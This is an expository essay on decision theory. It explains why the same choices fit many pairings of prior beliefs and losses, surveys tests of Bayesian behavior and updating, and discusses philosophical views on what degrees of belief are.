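The taxi in the commuter example fails Pearce's condition because a coin toss between the car and public transport beats it in both rain and sun. The condition also excludes some random choices between actions that are each best for some belief. For example, tossing a coin between cycling and driving gives an average loss of 5.5 in rain and 2.5 in sun, while public transport has lower losses of 5 and 2. Weak domination isn't enough to exclude an action, since going out in suede shoes was still optimal for someone certain of dry weather.

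Pearce's lemma is about single actions, but it is enough to fill in the second row of the table. If the likelihood is free, an observer can choose a separate posterior for each observation and the probability the person assigns to seeing it. The prior is then the average of the posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, and Bayes' theorem gives the likelihood. The woman with the backwards sky expects a clear sky with probability 0.30 and a dark one with probability 0.70, so her prior is the weighted average of her two posteriors, 0.2. A rule is therefore Bayes-optimal for some prior and likelihood whenever each of its choices is best for some belief.

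More data can again rule out some behavior. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) notes that with only one period, a rational agent could take an action exactly when it is a best response to some belief. Over several periods, how often the agent does something also matters. In one example, a firm can invest and later pull back. Some sequences of signals would lead a rational firm to do this, but no arrangement of signals could make it do so every time, because a firm that was sure to pull back would have no reason to invest.

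Action frequencies are also informative within a single period if the observer knows the prior. *Revealed Information* (2024) fixes a decision-maker's utility function and prior, and studies which action frequencies some source of information could explain. In one application, the analyst sees how often a judge grants bail but not what the judge knew about each defendant.

For example, suppose a man in the umbrella problem has the usual losses, gives rain a probability of 0.2 and understands his evidence, whatever it is. He leaves the umbrella only when his posterior is at most one in six, and his posteriors must average 0.2, so he has to carry it on at least 4 percent of days. He reaches that minimum if he is certain of rain on one day in 25 and has a posterior of exactly one in six on the others. If he carries it less often, no private source of information can account for his behavior.

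### When the loss is free

If we can choose any loss function, calling someone Bayes-optimal rules out no behavior. Suppose a person doesn't care about getting wet or carrying an umbrella, so every action has the same loss in every state. Every rule then has the same risk, and every rule is Bayes-optimal under every prior by definition, without the need for a theorem.

One could object that indifference of this kind explains nothing, and exclude it by requiring *strict* optimality, meaning that after each observation the action taken must have a lower expected loss than any other. This requirement rules out some behavior, but none in the original umbrella problem. Even "carry if clear" is strictly optimal for a man who uses his umbrella as a parasol and hates to get it wet. His loss could be 10 for carrying it in rain, 2 for being without it on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. With a prior of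 0.2 and a correct reading of the sky, he strictly prefers to carry it when the sky is clear and to leave it when the sky is dark.

This changes with three kinds of sky. Suppose the sky can be clear, gray or black, with probabilities 1/15, 1/3 and 3/5 before rain, and 3/5, 1/3 and 1/15 before a dry day. A person whose prior probability of rain is 0.5 then has posterior probabilities of rain of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose this person does A under a clear or black sky and B under a gray one.

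Let D(q) be the expected loss of A minus the expected loss of B when rain has probability q:

D(q) = q [L(rain, A) − L(rain, B)] + (1 − q) [L(dry, A) − L(dry, B)]

D is a straight line in q, so D(0.5) is the average of D(0.1) and D(0.9). For the rule to be strictly optimal, D must be negative at 0.1 and 0.9 and positive at 0.5. The average of two negative numbers can't be positive, so no choice of losses makes the rule strictly optimal.

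Changing the prior doesn't help either. It multiplies the odds of rain after every signal by the same factor, so the signals keep their order. With a prior of 0.2, the posteriors become about 0.03, 0.2 and 0.69. The gray sky is still in the middle, so D there is still a weighted average of two negative numbers. If the prior is 0 or 1, all three posteriors are equal, and no rule that changes with the sky can be strictly optimal.

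The exclusion depends on having more signals than states, which always makes some pattern impossible. With three kinds of weather and three signals, the posteriors need not lie on one line, and losses may exist that make A, B, A strictly optimal.

Ruling out A, B, A also requires a fixed likelihood and a loss that depends only on the state and action. An observer might want to relax either restriction. If the likelihood is free, the person may take a gray sky to be the surest sign of rain and treat clear and black skies as signs of dry weather. This changes the order of the signals and makes A, B, A as easy to explain as any other rule. If the loss can depend on the observation, suppose the person is embarrassed to be seen doing anything but A under a clear or black sky, or anything but B under a gray one. If the embarrassment is large enough, the rule is strictly optimal whatever the weather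 will be. The definition of a state can also introduce this dependence unnoticed. If "gray sky and rain" and "black sky and rain" are separate states, an ordinary loss on states and actions can already vary with the sky.

### Choices that a Bayesian would not make

Economists have asked what data could show that a person is not a Bayesian who minimizes expected loss. This is hard to test because an experimenter can rarely see what the person has perceived. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, derive a test that places no restrictions on perception. If the person is a Bayesian, replacing one action with another every time the person chose it should never raise their average utility.

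An earlier draft of *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2011) sets out the conditions. It assumes that people have learned how their perceptions relate to the results of their choices. In effect, this fixes the likelihood at its true value, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter does have to know how often each arrangement of the options occurs and how often the person takes each action under each arrangement. Utility must depend on the prize, not on where the prize is. At least one comparison between actions must be strict, because otherwise a utility function that gives every prize the same value would fit any behavior.

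Suppose a person chooses between two boxes, one with an apple and one with a pear, and the apple is in the left box in 80 percent of trials. If the person ignores all other clues and picks the left box at random in 60 percent of trials, their behavior fails the test. Their left picks yield the apple 80 percent of the time and their right picks 20 percent, so they would do better by always picking left if they prefer apples, or always picking right if they prefer pears. Only indifference between the fruits could explain the behavior, and the strictness condition excludes it.

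A person who makes many mistakes can still pass the test. If they like apples, the right box has to contain an apple at least half the times they pick it. The test therefore allows poor perception but not poor use of what the person has perceived.

The 2011 draft also reports a preliminary experiment with 25 subjects. In each round a subject saw three lists of 20 numbers and earned more by choosing the one with the largest sum. In some rounds the experimenters said all three lists were equally likely to be the best. In others they said the first list had a 40 or 45 percent chance and the other two were equally likely.

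Subjects chose the first list in 36.6 percent of the equal rounds, 58.9 percent of the 40 percent rounds and 72.1 percent of the 45 percent rounds. They found the best list in about 54 percent of rounds overall, with no significant difference between treatments. Caplin and Martin take this to mean that subjects used the hint but examined the alternatives less. The results fit the theory because, in every treatment, each list was the best one more than half the times subjects chose it, so always switching to another list would have found the best one less often.

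Further assumptions rule out more choices. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) test models in which people have a fixed capacity for perception that does not respond to incentives. Such a person should be unable to gain by switching actions or by using in one task the attention they gave to another. Someone who looks harder when more money is at stake could pass the 2015 test and fail this one, because they could have got the better information when the stakes were low. The 2025 test therefore uses existing experiments that varied the reward for a correct answer.

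### Beliefs that a Bayesian would not hold

Other tests look at stated beliefs instead of choices, which removes the loss function from the problem. Bayesian updating is often still hard to refute, as Shmaya and Yariv (2016) show in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*. An experimenter tests both whether subjects follow Bayes' rule and what they assume about the experiment's design. If nothing restricts those assumptions, any behavior is consistent with standard updating, including what looks like overconfidence or a stubborn refusal to change one's mind. The test can rule out Bayesian updating only when the procedure limits what subjects can assume, for example by generating the information during the experiment.

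Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, works out how much depends on such limits. Suppose many people share a prior, and an analyst observes their beliefs before and after each receives a signal. If the people are right about how often each signal occurs, their average posterior must equal their prior. Shmaya and Yariv allow them to be wrong about the frequencies, but not about which signals can occur. For a single event such as rain, the prior must then lie between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless nobody's belief changes.

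Molavi drops this requirement too and lets people expect signals that never come. In one example, everyone starts by giving an event a probability of 0.5, and then a quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest to 1. Bayes' rule permits every posterior to be higher than the prior if, for instance, each person thought there was an even chance of a signal that would have lowered the probability to 0.1. That signal never occurs, so the analyst sees every belief rise, which looks like wishful thinking if the event is pleasant.

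If there are finitely many states and the prior excludes none of them, this places no restriction on the posteriors. Bayes' rule still forbids people to give a positive probability to something they earlier considered impossible. In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) adds that when a quantity has no upper or lower limit, posteriors cannot on average have heavier tails than the prior, meaning that they cannot make extreme values disproportionately more likely.

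The restrictions return if the analyst can ask about everything the person is uncertain of, including the signals. In Molavi's simplest case, the person is uncertain about only one event, so the only possible posteriors are 0, 1 and the original prior. Evidence that moved someone from 0.5 to 0.8 would have to be something other than the event itself, so the analyst would have to ask about it too. Experimenters who control what subjects see may be able to list every uncertainty. This is much harder outside the laboratory, because an observer can seldom rule out a private signal.

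Another approach restricts the kind of process that people think they are watching. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026), in *Forecasts and Conditionally I.I.D. Models*, ask when a person's forecasts are consistent with learning about a process whose probabilities are unknown but fixed, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. With two periods and two outcomes, the forecasts are consistent if and only if they give heads followed by tails the same probability as tails followed by heads, and seeing an outcome does not lower the forecast probability of seeing it again next time.

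Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 and lowers it to 0.4 after seeing heads is committing the gambler's fallacy, which violates the second condition. Someone who raises the probability to 0.6 because heads are "on a streak" may be making the opposite mistake, but we can never detect a belief in streaks from two periods of forecasts, because a Bayesian who suspected a biased coin could give the same ones.

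With three outcomes, forecasts can meet both conditions and still be impossible. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe a voter who expects a politician to choose left, center or right policies with equal probability. After a left policy, the voter gives left a probability of 0.4 and center 0.5; after a center policy, the voter gives center 0.4 and left 0.5. The voter's probability of two left policies or two center policies is then 8/30, while the probability of one of each is 10/30. If a politician chooses left with a fixed probability l and center with a fixed probability c, the probability of two left or two center policies is l² + c², which is at least as large as 2lc, the probability of one of each. This inequality still holds after averaging over different politicians, so no uncertainty about the politician's type explains the voter's forecasts.

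Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tests two implications of Bayes' rule in an experiment with several rounds of evidence. The first is that the order of the evidence should not matter. The second is that a person's latest posterior should summarize everything seen so far, so two people who have both reached 0.7 should respond in the same way to the next signal, however they got there. According to Fudenberg and Lanzani, Sarnoff's results show that people violate the second implication more often.

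A defender of Bayesian updating could answer that the subjects doubted what they were told about the signals. Earlier signals would then affect how much they trusted the next one, so their belief about the state would not fully summarize what they had learned. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, make this kind of answer testable by restricting the form of the doubt. Their agent assigns probability τ to the signal being generated as stated and 1 − τ to it coming from some other source, then applies Bayes' rule.

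Doubt of this kind matters most when a signal is rare. Suppose people in need are twice as likely to ask for money as people who are not, and the prior probability of need is 0.5. If the recipient trusts the message completely, the posterior probability of need is 2/3, whether the request comes from a relative who often asks or an acquaintance who almost never does. Now suppose the message has a 1 percent chance of coming from a scammer who always asks. In Noor and Yang's example, the relative asks with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise, while the acquaintance asks with probability 0.0002 when in need and 0.0001 otherwise. The posterior stays at about 0.66 for the relative but drops to about 0.50 for the acquaintance.

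Distrust of the source can't account for every way of updating. If a person would rather bet on rain than on dry weather after hearing a signal from either of two sources, they must also prefer to bet on rain when unsure which of the two sent it. A well-known rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, which raises priors and likelihoods to powers, can violate this condition, and when it does, no amount of distrust reproduces it. Distrust seems to be common. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95 percent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the source of their information.

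## Why the same behavior fits many pairings of beliefs and goals

Economists test for Bayesian behavior by checking whether any pairing of a prior and a loss function fits what a person does. If one pairing fits, infinitely many others usually fit too, even when the likelihood is fixed and ties are not allowed, because choices depend only on how beliefs and losses combine.

### The exchange between prior and loss

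After seeing x, a Bayesian takes the action a that makes this sum smallest:

Σ_θ p(x | θ) π(θ) L(θ, a)

The sum is the expected loss multiplied by the total probability of x, which is the same for every action. The prior and the loss appear only as the product π(θ) L(θ, a), so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Let w be any function that gives each state a positive number, and define a new pairing:

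π′(θ) = w(θ) π(θ) / W
L′(θ, a) = L(θ, a) / w(θ)

Here W = Σ_θ w(θ) π(θ), which makes the new prior add up to 1. Multiplying the two lines gives π′(θ) L′(θ, a) = π(θ) L(θ, a) / W. The new pairing divides every action's sum by the same number, so the best action after each observation stays the same.

We can also add to the loss any term c(θ) that depends only on the state. This changes the sum by the same amount for every action, which is why adding 50 to both losses for rain didn't affect whether to take the umbrella. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, proves the exchange for utilities, and Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a version that includes the added term.

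Suppose Ann has the pairing from the earlier calculations, with a prior of 0.2 for rain and losses of 10 in rain and 2 on a dry day. Let w be 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for dry weather. The new prior for rain is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, the new prior for dry weather is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and W is 1. The losses become 10 / 2.5 = 4 in rain and 2 / 0.625 = 3.2 on a dry day. Suppose Ben has this second pairing.

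Under a dark sky, Ben's probability of rain is about 0.73, and he expects a loss of about 2.91 from leaving the umbrella and 0.87 from carrying it. Ann expects losses of 4 and 1.2, as before. For both of them, the expected loss from leaving it is 3⅓ times the expected loss from carrying it, so both carry it. Under a clear sky, Ben's probability of rain is about 0.22, and he leaves the umbrella, as Ann does. Ben thinks rain is much more likely than Ann does, but he minds it less and finds the umbrella more of a nuisance.

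Any prior strictly between 0 and 1 has losses to match:

| Prior probability of rain | Loss without umbrella in rain | Loss with umbrella on a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 (Ann) | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 (Ben) | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | 16 |

In each row, the prior probability of rain times the loss in rain is 2, and the prior probability of dry weather times the loss on a dry day is 1.6. An observer who saw how Ann responds to skies of every shade could work out the ratio of these products, 1.25, but nothing more about her beliefs or losses. An observer who knew only that she carries the umbrella under dark skies and not under others could just conclude that the ratio is between 0.375 and 3.5. When the losses were fixed at 10 and 2, the same habit put her prior probability of rain between 0.070 and 0.412. The same limits apply to inferring an AI system's goals from its behavior,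 because the algebra doesn't require the decision-maker to be a person.

If we only want to predict who will carry an umbrella, it makes no difference which pairing we use. Tsakas makes this point about insurance, but adds that the choice matters when we use someone's beliefs for another purpose, such as predicting whether they will book a vacation.

The pairing also matters when a person's beliefs change. Suppose a meteorologist convinces both Ann and Ben that it rains one day in five. Ann already thought so and behaves as before. Ben's probability of rain under a dark sky falls to 0.4, so he now expects a loss of 1.6 from leaving the umbrella and 1.92 from carrying it, and he starts leaving it at home. We could then tell the two apart, but only if we assume that both now have a prior of 0.2. If they treated the meteorologist's announcement as one more signal and agreed on its likelihood,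 it would multiply their odds of rain by the same factor, and they would still behave alike.

### A side bet on the weather

A more direct remedy is to offer Ann and Ben a bet that pays 3 if it rains and costs 2 if it stays dry. Ann's expected gain is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, so she refuses. Ben's is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so he accepts.

The idea of measuring beliefs by bets goes back to work by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that their approach treats utility as something objective, namely money. The calculation for Ann and Ben does the same, since it values a unit of money equally on rainy and dry days.

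Suppose Ben likes to spend his winnings outdoors, so money is worth less to him when it rains. If we divide its value by the same w as before, a unit is worth 0.4 in rain and 1.6 on a dry day. Winning 3 in rain is worth 1.2 to him, and losing 2 on a dry day costs him 3.2. His expected gain is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 3.2 = −1, so he refuses the bet, as Ann does.

Changing the stakes would not help us infer Ben's prior, because accepting a bet is another action with a consequence in each state, so the same exchange applies. To learn his prior from his bets, we have to assume that money has the same value to him in every state, which economists call *state-independent utility*. That is an assumption about his loss function, which we were trying to infer along with his prior.

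The assumption may be harmless for small bets on the weather, but often the person whose beliefs we want to know has a lot at stake. Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must give his recovery a probability of 0.9. But if she would value money nine times as much after his recovery, the same indifference implies a probability of 0.5.

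### Savage's axioms and the case of Mr. Smith

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the best-known attempt to derive both beliefs and utilities from choices. Savage listed postulates about a person's preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as though maximizing expected utility, with only one possible probability distribution. The third and fourth postulates limit how far preferences can depend on the state. The third requires that a person who prefers one prize to another keep that preference whatever event has occurred, unless the event makes no difference to any choice. The fourth requires that the prize not affect which of two events a person prefers to bet on.

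In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann challenged this approach in a private letter, later printed as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his example, which decision theorists still discuss, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to infer from his bets how likely he thinks it is to succeed. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli 2015) works through four ways her death might change how he values money.

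In one version, Mr. Smith would become cautious if his wife died. In that case x dollars would be worth √x to him, while if she lives they are worth x. He gives each outcome a probability of one half. He can bet on her death, or on another event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100 he prefers to bet on the other event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His preference between the two bets depends on the size of the prize, which violates the fourth postulate. If he would instead become an ascetic and want less money, he violates the third. An observer could discover either violation from his choices.

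But we can't detect the other two versions from Mr. Smith's choices. If his wife's death would leave him downhearted, so that every dollar was worth half as much to him, his choices would satisfy all of Savage's postulates. He thinks the operation has an even chance of success, but he bets like a man who values money equally in both states and gives success a probability of two thirds. If he would be devastated and no longer care about money, he bets like someone certain that she will live. Baccelli concludes that even when a person satisfies every postulate, their choices establish only that they give a probability above zero to any event that affects what they choose, and never that they think one event more likely than another.

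Savage replied to Aumann that the example describes the consequences badly, because $50 with Mr. Smith's wife alive and $50 with her dead are different prizes. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then need preferences about impossible options, such as one that gives Mr. Smith $50 and a living wife even if the operation kills her. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three ways of handling such options and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. Baccelli also objects that Savage's reply rules out by definition state-dependent utility, which insurance economists rely on all the time. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious but wrote, in correspondence Tsakas quotes, that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

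Choices can therefore refute Savage's postulates, but they can't test whether the probability Savage derives is what the person believes. Karni traces this to an unstated convention that a prize that is the same in every state has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this convention, and no pattern of choices could contradict it.

Assuming state-independent utility, where a prize has the same value in every state, doesn't pick out one pairing of beliefs and goals. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. Suppose that a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and that a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar at the lower rate and one that pays a dollar at the higher rate. If a dollar has the same value to the trader at both rates, the trader gives each rate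 a probability of 0.5. But the first bet pays 100 yen and the second pays 150, so if a yen has the same value at both rates, the trader must give the lower rate a probability of 0.6. Both accounts use state-independent utility and fit all the same choices, but a dollar and a yen can't both keep a constant value when the rate between them changes.

The statistician Herman Rubin drew the more radical conclusion that there is nothing to separate. *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior* (1987) starts from weaker axioms than Savage's and derives only the product of the prior and the utility. The product is enough to make a decision, since Ann can choose correctly by comparing 2 and 1.6 without knowing how much of each comes from belief. Rubin's approach needs no extra premise, but an observer can't use it to find out how likely Ann thinks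 rain is.

### Premises that would separate them

Karni and David Schmeidler, whose theorem Baccelli describes in detail, proposed asking Mr. Smith about imaginary lotteries in which chance decides his wife's fate as well as his winnings. Suppose a fair coin settles both, and she lives if it lands heads and dies if it lands tails. One lottery pays him $40 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays him nothing on heads and $60 on tails. The downhearted Mr. Smith prefers the first, because $60 after her death is worth only $30 to him. A man who valued money equally in both states would prefer the second. The coin sets the probabilities, so Mr. Smith's beliefs about the real operation do not affect his answer. We can therefore infer his utilities from his answers, and then infer his beliefs by comparing those utilities with his real bets.

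The extra premise is that the tastes he shows in imaginary lotteries are also the tastes behind his real bets. We can use his choices to test part of this premise, by checking whether he ranks prizes the same way in both settings once his wife's fate is fixed. We can't test all of it this way, because the theorem also uses comparisons between lotteries that give his wife different chances of survival. For example, nobody could offer him a choice between his wife certainly living and certainly dying in an operation whose outcome he can't affect. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use some preferences that are not choices, at least when people can't influence the events.

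Karni still relies on choices, but studies people who have some influence over how likely events are. Someone who gets a worrying cholesterol result can change their diet and buy life insurance. The diet changes the chance of a heart attack, and the insurance is in effect a bet on having one. This causes a problem for the exchange between prior and loss. Each diet has its own probabilities, so multiplying them by w gives a different total W for each diet, and the new pairing no longer divides every option's expected utility by the same number.

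The proposal assumes that the strength of a person's preference for one payment over another in a given state of health doesn't depend on the diet or the test result. Karni states this as an axiom about choices, so an experiment could refute it. The proposal can't help with the umbrella or Mr. Smith's operation, because Ann can't influence the weather and Mr. Smith can't influence the surgeon.

Another approach is to vary the person's information. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that an analyst can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two sources of information, if one source is strictly more informative than the other. If the analyst already knows how the signals depend on the state, one source is enough.

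In the umbrella problem, someone with a prior of p expects to see a dark sky with probability 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.40 for Ann and 0.55 for Ben. Both carry an umbrella when the sky is dark. If we see one of them carrying it on 40 percent of days, p must be 0.2, so that person has Ann's pairing.

This calculation assumes that the person expects dark skies as often as they actually occur. Suppose it rains one day in five but Ben's prior for rain really is 0.5. He will also see dark skies on 40 percent of days, so the calculation will wrongly give him a prior of 0.2. His umbrella habits alone can't reveal this mistake, since Molavi's results allow a Bayesian to be wrong about how often signals come. *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lu, lists two other premises: the person is a Bayesian, and signals change beliefs but not tastes.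 Choices could count against these premises together, since some combinations of choice frequencies would fit no pairing of prior and utilities.

UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* applies its method to discrimination. An employer may reject applicants from a group because it dislikes them or because it believes they would do the job less well. A single rejection could come from either motive, but a change in what the employer knows about the applicants should affect the two motives differently. Tsakas objects that the method needs many decisions about similar cases, which a company that hires often can provide. The method can't show what someone believes about a single event, such as the next presidential election.

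For single events, Tsakas proposes asking about a *proxy*, a second uncertain event that is related to the first but that the person has no separate reason to care about. In the example of the paralyzed husband, he enters a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares a great deal about whether he recovers, but once she knows, she doesn't care which pill he took. We can therefore offer her bets on the drug against the placebo that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each set of bets his health is the same, so money is worth the same to her whichever pill he got.

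Suppose these bets show that she would put the probability that he got the drug at 0.80 if he recovered and 0.40 if he stayed paralyzed. If r is her overall probability that he recovers, then 0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) must equal 0.50, her overall probability that he got the drug. So r is 0.25. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.50, her probability that he gets the placebo, gives a 10 percent chance that he recovers if he gets the placebo. This is also her probability that he would recover without the trial.

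Tsakas acknowledges that this works only if the wife doesn't care about the pill once she knows the result, believes the stated 50 percent, and thinks that a placebo has no effect on her husband's chances of recovery. Her choices can't test any of these premises. They can test only whether she thinks the pill and the recovery are connected, and only if we grant the first premise. Tsakas argues that we can choose the proxy to make the premises believable. It is easier to accept that a woman doesn't mind which pill cured her husband than that money would be worth as much to her if he stayed paralyzed.

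### Whether one pairing is the true one

Tsakas assumes that the wife has an actual belief, whether or not anyone can measure it, and notes that much of the theoretical literature treats belief as a parameter in a model. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that many probability distributions fit a person's preferences, but give reasons from economic theory for selecting one. Philosophers disagree about whether such a selection can be right or wrong.

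Interpretationists hold that a person's beliefs and desires are the ones that the best overall interpretation attributes to them. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. Karl's actions should make sense in light of his beliefs and desires, but Ann's and Ben's pairings meet that condition equally well. Lewis therefore added a principle of charity, under which Karl should be interpreted as believing and wanting roughly what someone with his history and evidence ought to. If Ann has always lived in a town where it rains one day in five, charity favors attributing to her a prior probability of rain of 0.2.

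Donald Davidson gave charity an even larger role. He argued that we can't understand people at all unless we assume they are right about most things, because we can identify a mistaken belief only against a background of beliefs we share. The best argument for interpretationism is that it fits how we learn what other people think. We look at what they do and what they have seen, not inside their heads. We assume they are being sensible and revise that assumption when we have to.

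Charitable interpretation goes wrong when people have unreasonable beliefs. Suppose Ben lives in the same town as Ann but expects rain on half of all days. A charitable interpreter would attribute to him a more accurate belief and a stronger dislike of getting wet than he has. Psychologists study such mistakes in their work on wishful thinking and overconfidence, and Tsakas warns that they can't measure them while making false assumptions about what people want. An interpretationist can reply that Ben also talks, and that a good interpretation has to make sense of his saying that it rains half the time. This is a good reply, but it relies on evidence other than his bets and umbrella habits. Economists have been wary of asking people what they believe, partly because, as Baccelli explains, they want the beliefs on which people are ready to act.

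Interpretationists can also appeal to simplicity and choose the pairing in which money has the same value in every state. But in the currency example, assuming that dollars have constant value is as simple as assuming that yen do, and the two assumptions attribute different probabilities to the trader. Baccelli adds that simplicity is a good reason to keep a doubtful assumption when a theory depends on it, but that most of economics works well without state-independent utility.

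Charity and simplicity may still leave more than one interpretation. Lewis thought that if two perfect but conflicting interpretations of Karl remained, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, accepted in *Real Patterns* (1991) that there might be no deeper fact to decide between them. He compared beliefs to patterns that help us predict what people do, and thought two different patterns might do this about equally well. Davidson compared the remaining choice between interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison doesn't fit Ann and Ben, because the two scales are ways of stating the same temperature, while Ann and Ben disagree about how often it will rain, and observing the weather will show which of them was closer.

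Davidson's comparison applies better to a rival account in Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). This account replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. Ann's belief in rain becomes 2.8 and her belief in dry weather becomes 8.2. These numbers add up to 11, so they are not probabilities. But if we also change the rule for combining beliefs with losses, so that it first subtracts 1 from each belief and divides the result by 9, Ann makes all the same choices. Zynda concluded that preferences alone can't show that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

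As a measure of the strength of Ann's beliefs, b seems to be only p in other units, since it ranks events in the same order and anyone can convert one into the other. But this doesn't save the argument that her beliefs must be probabilities because her preferences are orderly. The exchange between prior and loss creates a bigger problem, because it can reverse the order. Ann thinks rain is less likely than dry weather, while a person with a prior of 0.9 and losses to match thinks it is more likely, yet they make the same choices.

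In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued that theorems like Savage's neither explain what degrees of belief are nor show that rational people must have probabilistic ones. Real people often violate the axioms, and the theorems then assign them no beliefs, though they plainly have some. And if a person's beliefs and utilities were by definition whatever made their choices maximize expected utility, anyone whose preferences satisfied the axioms would maximize it automatically, so advising them to do so would be pointless.

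A defender might say that a person has the beliefs of the idealized agent whose choices are closest to theirs. This deals with people who make occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help us choose between Ann's pairing and Ben's, because any real person's choices are equally close to both.

Realists hold that a degree of belief is a state of a person's mind or brain, which combines with the person's aims to produce choices. Their best example is Mr. Smith, a surgeon whose wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances. If he thinks they are even, that is the answer, however he bets and even if he lost all interest in money. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences at all. No bet could measure the monk's beliefs, but it seems wrong to say that he has none.

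Interpretationists reply that nothing in a brain state marks it as a belief, so someone still has to decide which states are beliefs. Suppose a scientist finds a quantity in Ann's brain that rises with evidence of rain and is unaffected by how much she minds getting wet. It looks like a belief about rain, but the scientist still couldn't tell whether it stood for Ann's probability of 0.2 or Ben's of 0.5. Ben's odds of rain are always four times Ann's, and every piece of evidence multiplies both by the same factor, so the quantity would track either probability equally well as it was updated.

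A realist can answer that the scientist needs a point of comparison. Suppose one in five balls in a bag is red. If the quantity has the same value when Ann thinks about rain as when she thinks about drawing a red ball from the bag, the scientist has a good reason to read it as 0.2. This assumes that Ann believes what she has been told about the bag and that the quantity works the same way for balls as for weather, but these assumptions are easier to check than whether a dollar is worth as much to her when it rains as when it doesn't.

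## How free-energy theorists use the theorem

Researchers who fit Bayesian models to people's choices face the problem of Ann and Ben whenever they want to know both what a subject believes and wants. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, including Friston, described this problem in general terms in *Observing the Observer (I)* (2010). An experimenter knows what a subject saw and did, and must infer the subject's prior beliefs and loss function. They called this the *inverse* problem because decision theory usually starts with beliefs and losses and derives the best action.

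They cite the complete class theorem to show that the inverse problem always has a solution. Their introduction applies the theorem to "any admissible decision rule", and their methods section applies it to "any given policy or decision-rule". Both versions leave the loss function free, while Wald's theorem holds it fixed. With the loss function free, the word "admissible" makes no difference, because every rule is optimal under a constant loss. The broader wording is therefore true, but not because of Wald's theorem. It holds for every deterministic rule even if the rule must be the only optimal one, because the methods section also leaves the subject's likelihood free.

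Daunizeau and colleagues add, also correctly, that the solution is never unique. Doubling all the losses changes no choice, and a change in the prior can be offset by a change in the loss, so many pairs of prior and loss that differ in more than their units fit the same behavior.

### Restoring a single answer

Their remedy is to treat the experimenter as a Bayesian too. The experimenter writes down a *perceptual model*, which is the subject's supposed prior and likelihood, and a *response model*, which describes how the subject's beliefs lead to choices, reaction times or brain activity. The response model includes the loss function. The experimenter then puts priors on the unknown parameters of both models and updates them on the subject's behavior.

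In their example, subjects estimate the average of a noisy signal from as few samples as possible. Suppose each sample has a variance of 1 and the subject's prior for the average is a normal distribution with mean 0 and precision λ, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The loss is the squared error plus a cost c for each sample. After n samples the subject expects a total loss of

1/(λ + n) + cn,

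which is smallest when n = 1/√c − λ. A subject with λ = 2 and c = 0.01 takes 8 samples. So does a subject with λ = 12 and c = 0.0025, who has a firmer prior but minds sampling less. The number of samples can't tell them apart, but their estimates can. If the samples average 5, the first subject answers 4 and the second answers 2, because the firmer prior pulls the estimate further toward 0. If the samples average 0, both answer 0. Daunizeau and colleagues point out that stronger signals make the parameters easier to recover, so experimenters should choose their signals with this in mind.

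The method works here because the experimenter assumes that an error of a given size is equally bad whatever the true average is. Without this assumption, either prior could explain either subject's behavior, because a change in the loss function can offset a change in the prior. The assumption is reasonable when the experimenter pays subjects for accuracy, but it is harder to defend outside the laboratory.

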